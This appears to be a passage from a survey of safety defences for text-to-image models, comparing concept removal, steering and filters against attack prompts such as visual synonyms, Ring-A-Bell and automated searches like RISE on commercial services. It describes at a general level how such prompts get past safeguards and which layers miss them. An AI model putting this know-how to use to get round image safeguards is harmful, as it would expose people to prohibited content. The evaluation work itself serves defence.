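Existing defences rank in almost the same order on explicit prompts, represented here by I2P, as on the other two kinds. The full results have 17 entries for these defences, including Safe Latent Diffusion at three strengths. The rank correlation between I2P and visual synonyms is 0.92, and between I2P and Ring-A-Bell it is 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

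The I2P score is a much poorer guide to how many violations remain. SafeGuider let through 7% on I2P but 37% on visual synonyms. Part of this gap arises because the undefended model also produced far more nudity from visual synonyms than from I2P. Relative to the undefended model on the same prompts, SAeUron prevented 76% of the flagged pictures on I2P but only 29% on visual synonyms, and SafeGuider prevented 84% and 62%. CAD was almost equally effective on both, at 91% and 88%, while ESD prevented less than a fifth on either. A poor I2P score is therefore a good reason to reject a defence, but a good score does not show that the defence will work on other prompts.

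The differences between the best defences are uncertain because the test sets are small, with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 89 visual synonyms for nudity. On the visual synonyms, AEGIS head steering left 3 flagged pictures and ConceptPrune left 10. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates, about 1% to 9% and 6% to 20%, overlap.

In the MMA-Diffusion column, the detection counts for the existing defences fit a set of about 1,000 prompts. NudeNet made only one detection for AEGIS head steering, which would be 0.1% of such a set, but the published figure is 1%. Huang and colleagues may have tested their own method on fewer prompts.

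### What NudeNet flagged

The choice of labels also affects the ranking. Huang and colleagues report the number of detections for each body part, so the next table can leave out feet, armpits, bellies and male chests. It counts only detections of genitals, female breasts, buttocks and anuses, and one picture can contain several.

| Defence | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
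| None | 148 | 181 | 116 |
| ESD | 97 | 82 | 62 |
| SAFREE | 19 | 115 | 26 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| CAD | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| ConceptPrune | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| AEGIS head steering | 5 | 7 | 4 |

By this count, AEGIS head steering no longer has a clear lead. AdvUnlearn had fewer detections on I2P and Ring-A-Bell, and only two more on visual synonyms. NudeNet flagged about 15 of AdvUnlearn's visual synonym pictures, but at most six can contain one of these body parts. On MMA-Diffusion, 77 of AdvUnlearn's 79 detections were armpits.

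Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, also found that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures. They replaced it with a judge based on LlavaGuard that checks for recognisable explicit nudity. Such a judge would probably lower many of the scores in the first table, especially for defences that leave people partly clothed.

### Violence, and the claim about words

Huang and colleagues argue that visual synonyms get past defences that rely on a prompt's wording or on a named concept. The nudity results mostly support this. NudeNet still flagged 49% of the pictures made from visual synonyms with SafeCLIP, the retrained text encoder, and 55% with the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. The violence results fit the claim much less well.

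| Defence | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 49% | 65% |
| ESD | 8% | 24% | 30% |
| CAD | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| SafeGuider | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| SAFREE | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| SafeCLIP | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| AEGIS head steering | 1% | 3% | 0% |

SafeCLIP and the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion both scored 5% on visual synonyms, and SAFREE scored 8%. All three define unsafe content through language, and all three did better than CAD, which acts inside the denoiser. With 121 prompts in the set, 5% is about six pictures. AEGIS head steering scored 0%, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

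One possible explanation is that some of the violence prompts still contain violent language, as the published example with an injured person does. A text-based defence could respond to that language without linking red paint to blood.

AdvUnlearn is another exception, because it also works on the text encoder but was one of the best defences against visual synonyms for nudity. How broadly a method defines the concept and how strongly it intervenes may matter more than whether it acts on text.

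### Giving the other defences the same kind of data

Visual synonyms are in-domain for AEGIS head steering but not for the existing defences. To test how much this matters, Huang and colleagues retrained three of the existing defences with visual synonyms. The table gives the nudity results. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match harmless prompts. Higher CLIP scores and lower FIDs are better.

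| Method | Visual synonym pictures flagged | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80% | 30.58 | 69.4 |
| ESD, retrained | 0% | 29.56 | 70.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17% | 28.80 | 77.4 |
| AdvUnlearn, retrained | 0% | 29.59 | 70.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 11% | 30.63 | 72.3 |
| ConceptPrune, retrained | 7% | 29.85 | 82.9 |
| AEGIS head steering | 3% | 30.21 | 69.0 |

Retraining turned ESD from one of the worst defences on this test into one of the best. Its violence rate also fell from 30% to 0%. The original gap between ESD and AEGIS head steering is therefore weak evidence of which technique better blocks visual synonyms.

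Huang and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage comes from choosing the right heads and steering them adaptively, not simply from the data. They point to the loss of quality in the retrained methods, which is clear for ConceptPrune but small for ESD, while AdvUnlearn's quality improved. By these figures, choosing heads makes the pictures slightly better but does not improve protection against visual synonyms.

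AEGIS head steering could still have an advantage on other prompts. It let through at most 9% on I2P, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, although none of these were in its tuning data. Huang and colleagues tested the retrained methods only on visual synonyms, so their results don't show whether the retrained ESD would still fail on Ring-A-Bell. The zeros may not hold for every visual synonym, because the same rewriting procedure probably produced both the training and the test prompts.

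The published violence results for the retrained AdvUnlearn are probably a copying error. The success rate and both quality scores are identical to ConceptPrune's nudity results. The success rate, 6.74%, equals 6 of the 89 nudity prompts, but no whole number of the 121 violence prompts gives that rate.

### Newer backbones

AEGIS head steering transferred well to Stable Diffusion 2.1 after Huang and colleagues repeated the search for heads. It let through 2% of visual synonyms for nudity and 4% for violence. Ring-A-Bell prompts were harder to block, with 17% of the pictures from nudity prompts still flagged, compared with 9% on version 1.4.

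Fewer defences support FLUX.1-dev, and Farashah and colleagues describe concept removal on transformer-based models like it as largely unexplored. Huang and colleagues therefore compared their method with only four others. The simplest is a negative prompt, a description of unwanted content that replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. The table gives the nudity results.

| Defence | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
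|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 39% | 86% | 85% |
| Negative prompt | 16% | 16% | 69% | 67% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 34% | 33% | 85% | 70% |
| EraseAnything | 37% | 22% | 70% | 81% |
| DES | 34% | 42% | 87% | 82% |
| AEGIS head steering | 13% | 7% | 48% | 40% |

AEGIS head steering has the lowest rate in every column, but its rates on Ring-A-Bell and visual synonyms are still high. On I2P, it beats a negative prompt by only about two pictures. For violence, it let through 26% of visual synonyms, compared with 43% for a negative prompt.

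The rows of the nudity table do not seem to be based on the same number of prompts. The percentages for the undefended model fit totals of 100, 100, 95 and 89 prompts across the columns. Almost all the percentages for the defences fit 67 prompts in every column, although the unrounded 39.70% for AEGIS head steering on visual synonyms fits neither 67 nor 89. The defences can be compared with one another, but the drop from 85% to 40% may partly reflect a change of prompts. With 67 prompts, the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 29% to 52%.

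The published violence results for FLUX.1 also overstate one improvement. Under Ring-A-Bell, the share of pictures flagged is listed as 86.32% without a defence and 12.34% with AEGIS head steering. The first figure is identical to the nudity result, and no whole number of the 235 violence prompts produces it. Two of the weaker defences left 37% and 39% of the pictures flagged, so the true rate without a defence may be closer to 40%.

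### Generators built on multimodal language models

Some newer generators are multimodal language models, which can process and produce both text and pictures. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They switched off all external safety measures, so the results describe the models themselves. They collected 1,184 unsafe prompts, made ten pictures from each and judged the pictures with a moderation service that agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample.

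The gap was especially large on 30 long, detailed prompts that openly ask for unsafe content. On average, the judge flagged 28% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20% from its faster Turbo version. For the multimodal models, the share ranged from 30% for TokenFlow to 61% for Janus Pro.

Leng and colleagues attribute part of this gap to Stable Diffusion's failure to follow the prompts. In a sample of 50 prompts from 4chan, 80% of the pictures from the Large version and 66% from Turbo were garbled or showed only text. No multimodal model exceeded 4.5%. The rates were similar when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, so those words were not the cause. Almost all the garbled or text-only pictures counted as safe. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, both versions of Stable Diffusion scored zero because they could not follow them,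 while Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U scored 18% to 24%.

A second judge, the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, gave a less consistent result. On the shorter versions of the 30 prompts, it flagged 39% of Janus's pictures and 40% of TokenFlow's, compared with 41% and 43% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion and 49% for FLUX.1-schnell. Its verdicts matched people's less often, on 74% of the sample.

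The gap also disappears with clearly worded prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, found an average risk ratio of 89% for both Janus Pro and FLUX.1, and 92% for Stable Diffusion 3. A prompt counts towards this ratio if either of two pictures contains the risky content. The comparison is biased towards higher rates for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, because the benchmark includes only prompts that had worked on those two models. It still suggests that understanding the prompt matters more than the type of generator.

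Leng and colleagues did not test concept removal, steering or visual synonyms. They describe most of these models as autoregressive, meaning they predict a picture piece by piece. AEGIS head steering and Safe Latent Diffusion act during denoising, so providers could not apply them to autoregressive models without changes.

### Do independent tests agree?

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods and settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pictures were judged using a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about each one. The paper reports the erasure proportion, the percentage by which a method reduces the number of unsafe pictures. The table gives results for methods aimed at the same four nudity keywords.

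| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 97% | 94% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 91% | 51% |
| Negative prompt | 83% | 6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 92% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 67% | 3% |
| UCE | 65% | 49% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 44% |

A negative prompt prevented more nudity than AdvUnlearn on I2P but almost none on Ring-A-Bell. This is stronger evidence than Huang and colleagues' results that scores on ordinary prompts can be misleading. The rank correlation between the columns, including two methods omitted from the table (ESD-x and SPM), is 0.65, compared with 0.90 in the earlier test. AdvUnlearn's improvement on Ring-A-Bell is consistent with its training against optimised prompts.

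Results also depend on how many concepts a provider tries to remove. ESD-u reduced nudity on I2P by 64% when it targeted only nudity, and violence by 18% when it targeted only violence. When it targeted 14 keywords covering nudity, violence and horror, it reduced unsafe pictures of all three kinds by only 6%. AdvUnlearn reduced them by 71% with the same keywords. Testing a defence on one concept may therefore not show how well it will work in a service that has to block several.

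ESD looks much stronger here than in Huang and colleagues' main table, where it had no effect on Ring-A-Bell. Much of the difference is due to the counting rule. In the stricter count of body parts, ESD reduced detections on Ring-A-Bell by 55%, from 181 to 82, which is close to Chen and colleagues' 44%. The gap is larger on I2P, at 34% compared with 64%.

*ActErase* (2026) reports similar results for ConceptPrune, with 9% on I2P, 3% on MMA-Diffusion and 14% to 22% on three versions of Ring-A-Bell. For UCE it reports 63% on I2P, whereas Huang and colleagues found 18%. Huang and colleagues' version of UCE had an FID of 110, far worse than the unmodified model's 69, so it may have blocked nudity partly by lowering image quality overall. The I2P prompts probably differed too, because one defence in *ActErase* let through 98% of them, more than twice the rate of Huang and colleagues' undefended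 model.

*ActErase* also reports rates of about 1% or less for STEREO, which Huang and colleagues did not include. However, *TINA+* (2026), a latent inversion attack that uses no prompt, recovered nudity in 97% of cases against STEREO and 92% against AdvUnlearn.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also tests nine defences across several categories. Methods that fine-tune the model generally did better than steering or direct weight edits, but no method handled every category well, and all were weak on copyrighted content. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that Safe Latent Diffusion, a steering method, outperformed every fine-tuned method at its maximum setting. The two studies used different methods and settings, so they do not establish that either approach is generally stronger.

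The same benchmark gives the clearest independent evidence on filters. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average risk ratio fell from 79% without a filter to 12% with a keyword list, 51% with Q16 and about 25% with NSFW Text Classifier (the published average of 17% does not match the results for the individual categories). Combining these three with another image filter reduced the ratio to 9%. The researchers compiled the keyword list for the benchmark's categories, so it was tested on the kind of prompts it was built for.

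The ranking changed when the researchers used five attacks to rewrite the prompts. MMA-Diffusion often got past the keyword list but did worst against the text classifier, which could still detect the unsafe meaning. Attacks that reword prompts with a language model did better against the text classifier. They include PGJ, which Huang and colleagues used to make their visual synonyms. A keyword list and a text classifier can therefore cover some of each other's gaps, but attacks still sometimes succeeded when the researchers combined all four filters.

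## What robustness costs in harmless images

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making every picture worse, so a safety test also has to measure the effect on harmless requests. A filter's main drawback is that it refuses some of these requests. Concept removal and steering change what the model draws, so users may get a picture with a missing object, a wrong colour or a distorted scene. Most papers measure this loss of quality with FID and CLIP score, which miss many of these errors.

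### What FID and CLIP score compare

FID compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. An image classifier called Inception-v3 converts each picture into a list of numbers describing its features. The program then calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each collection (the covariance describes how they vary together):

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

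The first term compares the average features and the second compares their variation; tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula does not include the prompts, so FID might hardly change if a model drew convincing cats when asked for dogs and convincing dogs when asked for cats. *CADMA* (2026) points out that FID also combines realism and variety in one number, so we can't tell from a change in the score which of them changed.

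Small samples can inflate FID, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) recommends using more than 50,000 pictures. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 68.6 in the test by Huang and colleagues, who used 1,000 prompts, and 17.2 in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which used 10,000 pictures. Sample size probably explains most of this difference. FIDs from different papers are therefore not comparable. Even within one paper, the bias can vary from model to model, according to research that *TRIG* (2026) summarises.

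FID can improve without the pictures getting better. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) improved the score substantially just by matching the mix of object classes that a classifier recognised in the real pictures. *Rethinking FID* found that the score contradicts human raters.

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a picture and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for judging captions. Unlike FID, it depends on the prompt, but CLIP summarises the whole picture in one embedding, so the score captures limited local detail (*RA-ClipScore* (2026)). A picture can score well with the right objects in the wrong arrangement, and the score is largely insensitive to word order and negation, as *When Cultures Meet* (2025) explains. If a user asks for a small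 blue book on a large red one and the picture swaps the colours, the score may barely fall.

### Low success rates from ruined pictures

FID and CLIP score can both detect a complete collapse, such as the one Huang and colleagues caused by steering random attention heads. NudeNet flagged none of the resulting pictures for I2P or Ring-A-Bell and 1% for MMA-Diffusion, compared with 2%, 9% and 1% for the selected heads. Ranking by attack success rate alone would therefore put the random heads first. Only the quality scores show the damage, with an FID of 260 instead of 69 and a CLIP score of 22 instead of 30.

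Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *OPSD-Erase* for Z-Image, a newer model that uses flow matching. They used two methods to remove all seven I2P categories of inappropriate content from the model, and measured the damage with GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number and colours.

| Model | I2P pictures flagged | GenEval |
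|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, unmodified | 12.2% | 61.2 |
| With a version of ESD | 1.3% | 14.5 |
| With OPSD-Erase | 4.1% | 55.2 |

OPSD-Erase trains on the edited model's own unfinished pictures. At each step, a frozen copy of the original model predicts how the picture would continue if the prompt named a safe subject, and training moves the edited model towards that continuation. For prompts without the unwanted concept, the edited model learns to match the original. Both methods used the same backbone, so the collapse came from how the ESD version removed the concepts. The ESD version scored 54.1 on GenEval when it removed only sexual content, so the number of concepts also mattered.

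### Losses that the standard scores understate

Most defences do less obvious damage. Yousaf and colleagues measured it with TIFA, a test that breaks each prompt into questions about objects, colours, numbers, actions and positions. They generated one picture for each of 4,081 harmless prompts, and a vision-language model answered 25,829 questions about the pictures. The TIFA score is the percentage of answers that match the prompt.

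The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the share of prompts that led to detected nudity, averaged across I2P's sexual prompts and four collections of attack prompts. DES retrains the text encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards those of safe prompts. SAGE is the researchers' own method.

| Defence | TIFA | CLIP score | FID | Average attack success rate |
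|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4% |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 38.1% |

DES is the clearest example of the illusion in the paper's title. Its FID is better than the undefended model's and its CLIP score is only one point lower, but its TIFA score is almost five points lower overall and 13 points lower on questions about food. AdvUnlearn has the lowest attack success rate and one of the largest losses, with its score on counting questions falling from 63.6 to 44.5.

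The CLIP score reflects these losses and ranks the models in the same order as TIFA, except for a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. Its main problem is that it makes the losses look smaller, because the models' scores span about 4 points, compared with 16 on TIFA. FID is more misleading here because it ranks two of the defences above the undefended model.

Losses are larger on more complex prompts. On GenEval prompts with two objects, the undefended model succeeded 34.9% of the time, compared with 20.5% for AdvUnlearn and 8.8% for MACE. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, GPT-4o scored the undefended model at 56.1, DES at 44.5 and AdvUnlearn at 34.0.

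The size of the loss can also depend on the implementation. SafeCLIP has the worst TIFA score in the table, but Huang and colleagues found that it had a slightly better FID than the undefended model and almost the same CLIP score. Huang and colleagues used the published version, while Yousaf and colleagues followed the set-up from a later paper.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute much of the damage to changes in the text encoder. When training moves unsafe prompts towards safe ones, it can also pull harmless prompts closer together, so "two dogs" and "three dogs" may become harder to distinguish. They measure the spread of the embeddings as the average squared distance from their mean:

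S = (1/B) · Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Here zᵢ is the embedding of one of B harmless prompts and z̄ is the mean embedding. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for prompts about food, the category with the largest loss. AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 72%.

SAGE adds two penalties to DES. One applies when the spread of the embeddings falls below its original value, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The first penalty alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. This suggests that shrinking embeddings cause some of the damage, and it is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the spread directly.

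SAGE was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time on average and 30.8% of the time on Ring-A-Bell. It also requires a named concept, and the tests did not include visual synonyms.

### Damage to related concepts

TIFA covers harmless prompts in general, but an edit may do most of its damage to concepts close to the removed one. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark to measure this. Its 5,056 prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". If "car" is removed, the model should no longer draw a red car but should still draw a bus.

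The researchers applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept.

| Model | Concepts that should be gone | Concepts that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93% | 92% |
| With UCE | 30% | 67% |
| With RECE | 23% | 58% |
| With MACE | 29% | 55% |
| With AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% |
| With ESD | 33% | 54% |
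| With SPM | 34% | 53% |

Removing a concept did the most damage to the concepts closest to it. After removing "blue couch", for example, models could no longer draw a blue chair. Removal was also less effective the further a description was from the original wording. Models that no longer drew a bird for "bird" still drew one for "red bird".

Removing a general category hardly affected its members. With "vehicle" removed, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the unmodified model. The rate was at least 75% in nine of the eleven categories. An edit can therefore affect concepts it should leave alone while missing ones it should remove, perhaps because a blue chair is closer to a blue couch in the model than a bicycle is to the word "vehicle".

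Attributes of the removed object also moved to other objects. When a prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model edited to remove couches could draw blue plants. Such errors occurred in 35% of the unmodified model's pictures and 52% to 61% of the edited models' pictures.

Saha and colleagues removed objects more thoroughly by also removing their variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Removing the variants one at a time worked better than removing them all at once. Someone still has to list the variants, which is harder for a concept like violence than for an object like a couch, and the benchmark covers only everyday objects.

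### Tomatoes and mannequins

The most relevant harmless pictures for a defence against visual synonyms are hard negatives, which resemble prohibited content but are recognisably something else. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write five prompts for pictures that resemble violence and five for pictures that resemble nudity. One describes a chef vigorously chopping red tomatoes, with pulp and juice visible, and another a headless mannequin in beige shapewear.

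On the nudity set, the undefended model had a CLIP score of 33.1, compared with 33.4 for ESD, 31.1 for AdvUnlearn and 30.7 for CAD. ESD's good score is not impressive, because it had also missed most visual synonyms for nudity. Huang and colleagues note that many existing defences leave hard negatives mostly unharmed because they miss visual synonyms too.

Across their results, defences that let through more visual synonyms tended to better preserve hard negatives, which are harmless look-alikes. The rank correlation is about 0.5 for nudity, across 16 defences and settings, and 0.6 for violence, across 11. SafeGen is one exception. It let through 24% of the nudity synonyms, fewer than most defences, but had the highest hard-negative score of any existing defence, at 34.0.

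AEGIS head steering scored 35.3 for nudity and 34.8 for violence, both about two points above the undefended model. A defence that left these images unchanged would have matched the undefended model. The higher scores could reflect the small number of prompts or a change that raises CLIP scores, and they do not establish that the tomato juice still appeared in the images. A more convincing test would use hundreds of hard negatives and use questions to check specific details, as TIFA does.

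Retraining existing defences on visual synonyms lowers image quality on ordinary prompts and can also damage hard negatives. In the published examples, the retrained versions distort some hard negatives, but Huang and colleagues do not score these images.

A more precise defence could still allow pictures of mannequins, because a viewer can tell a mannequin from a nude person. But when red paint looks like blood, even a better-engineered defence cannot block the picture for someone who wants blood without also blocking it for an artist who wants paint.

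### How much loss is acceptable

The right balance depends on who uses the model and how often they attack it. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, and 1% of them are attack prompts like those in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues. About 4 of those attacks would produce nudity with AdvUnlearn, compared with 12 with SAGE. But if the other requests resembled TIFA's prompts, AdvUnlearn would get about 77,000 more details wrong than SAGE, or roughly three for every four harmless pictures.

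A service for children might accept that, and its users may not mind if a picture has two dogs instead of three. An illustrator who needs exactly three would probably choose another tool. Yousaf and colleagues warn that a large loss of quality can make unrestricted models more attractive; where those models are freely available, a stricter defence could protect fewer people.

Some of the loss is avoidable. SAGE recovered most of what DES had lost on TIFA, while the average attack success rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. In the Side Effect Evaluation, SPM preserved the least, yet it also removed the least.

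But even a careful method does not remove the conflict entirely. SAGE's second penalty shifts the embeddings towards "nudity" before comparing neighbouring prompts, so that preserving their similarities does not also restore the unsafe concept. When Yousaf and colleagues left out this shift, the CLIP score rose slightly, from 26.4 to 26.5, but the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts rose from 2.8% to 14.0%.

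## What happens on commercial image services

Most of the tests described so far applied one safety measure to an open model. Commercial services combine several measures, keep the details private and can change them at any time. Outside researchers can only send requests and look at what comes back, so they often can't tell which measure stopped a request. The companies' own documents provide part of the missing information.

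### The layers that companies describe

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the checks on a request in this order:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks all the text and images that go into the image generator, and can stop the process there.
3. The generator makes the picture.
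4. The monitor checks the finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the policies.

OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about the intent of a prompt and the content policies. The monitor also checks the picture, so it could catch a visual synonym that looked harmless as text. When users upload a photograph for editing, the service also analyses it together with the instruction.

Safety training can change what the generator draws. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), the service's "thinking" mode has learned to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. A user who asks for gore may therefore get a milder picture instead of a refusal.

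Account enforcement is the least documented layer. OpenAI reports that it monitors use live and afterwards, but both cards mention suspending accounts only for biological misuse. Suspensions could also help limit nudity and gore, because automated attacks need many attempts. A provider that closed accounts after a few dozen blocked requests could stop such an attack without improving its filters, although the attacker could open new accounts.

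Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, provides less detail. It lists filtered training data, several kinds of safety training, filters in the finished product and attack tests by specialist teams, but gives no violation rates.

The protection can also depend on the settings a customer chooses. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that developers who use OpenAI's GPT-Image models can choose between two moderation levels, and that the lower one is much more permissive than the default.

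### What each layer caught

For the April card, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce violations and generated pictures from them. It had an automatic grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. OpenAI then measured how many of the violations each layer would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
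| Violations the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced violations less than a third as often, but the checks missed a larger share of them, so the final rates are almost the same. Thinking mode probably removes the most obvious violations, which are also the easiest for the checks to catch.

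The two checks mostly fail on different pictures, so together they are much stronger than either one alone. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violations that the image check missed (69%), not far below its 77% for all violations. In thinking mode, it caught 46% of the violations that the image check missed, compared with 48% overall. An attacker can weaken the benefit of using two checks by looking specifically for prompts that get past both.

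The table shows the September card's results by category for the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, with Images 2.0 in the last column for comparison.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
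| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

The service handles sexual prompts almost entirely by blocking them. Most violent prompts produced an image that counted as safe, either because the generator softened the request or because OpenAI's policy allows a fair amount of violence.

The improvement over Images 2.0 is uncertain. The percentages for sexual prompts fit a set of 193, which would mean one unsafe picture instead of four. OpenAI says that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant, and that its automatic labels may contain errors. The rate also depends on the test. For Images 2.0, it is 0.9% in the April card and 1.64% in the September card.

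Neither card reports what share of harmless requests the service refuses, so these results don't show how much the measures behind the low rates inconvenience ordinary users.

### Rates for an attacker who keeps trying

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured what a persistent attacker could achieve. Their system, RISE, automatically searches for prompts that work on a given service, using the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. It made as many as 4,000 attempts per service for nudity. Its success rates therefore do not measure how often ordinary users receive prohibited pictures.

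The researchers' employer, White Circle, also has an interest in the outcome. It sells software that checks the inputs and outputs of companies' AI models, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026), and its *Control AI Safety* page advertises automated attack tests. Evidence that the built-in protections of large services fail could help it sell both. However, the researchers counted only explicit violations that people had confirmed, which roughly halved the nudity rates on DALL·E 3 compared with those from their automatic judge.

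The nudity test had an exploratory stage and a final stage that focused on what had worked. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of three tries produced a confirmed violation.

| Service | Exploratory stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | – |

Leonardo.ai's rate comes from the exploratory stage, so it should be compared with the first column. By that comparison, the attack succeeded almost eight times as often on Leonardo.ai as on DALL·E 3, rather than three times.

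GPT-Image-2 appears to be the developer version of the generator in ChatGPT Images 2.0, which allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's results. A rate of 3.3% over three tries means that between 1.1% and 3.3% of individual attempts succeeded. OpenAI's 2.07% for sexual prompts is within that range, even though OpenAI fixed its prompts in advance and RISE could adapt its prompts. OpenAI's sexual category is probably broader than explicit nudity, which would make violations easier to produce.

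For the other categories, Kharlapenko and colleagues adjusted most of the rates for their judge's false alarms instead of having people check every flagged picture.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The two newer models did much worse than DALL·E 3 on graphic violence and self-injury, but slightly to moderately better on hate and suicide. The comparison isn't exact, because a different language model wrote the DALL·E 3 prompts for violence and self-injury. The researchers switched to it after the usual model's prompts had produced too few violations in those categories, so using the usual model throughout would probably have widened the gap.

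Differences in policy may explain some of the results for violence. The list of harmful content in Google DeepMind's model card includes sexually explicit material and encouraging violence against people, but not gore as such, so Google may permit some pictures that Kharlapenko and colleagues count as violations. A difference in policy is less likely to explain the 47% for self-injury, since the card lists the promotion of suicide as an example of dangerous content.

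The adjusted rates are also rougher than the nudity rates. On Nano Banana 2, the judge flagged 54.9% of the violence prompts, and the researchers multiplied this by the judge's precision of 38%. That precision applies to single pictures, but the success rate counts prompts, which can have up to three pictures each. If the judge flags all three and each has an independent 38% chance of being a real violation, there is a 76% chance that at least one is. The adjustment can therefore understate success for prompts with several flagged pictures.

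### Earlier attacks, tested again

The same researchers re-tested several attacks whose developers had reported success on DALL·E 3. Two of these, FGPI and RPG-RT, train a language model to write attack prompts and had reported success rates of 86% and 31% respectively. PGJ, the perception-guided attack that produces visual synonyms, had got 60.5% of its pornographic prompts past DALL·E 3's safety checker in 2024.

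| Attack | Re-tested on | Successes by the attack's own type of judge | Successes by calibrated or human judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI | Open model with OpenAI's moderation | 55 of 75 prompts | 5 of 75 prompts |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts | 3 of 990 attempts |
| PGJ | DALL·E 3 | 0% | 0% |
| SneakyPrompt | DALL·E 3 | 0% | 0% |
| MACPrompt | DALL·E 3 | 0% | 0% |

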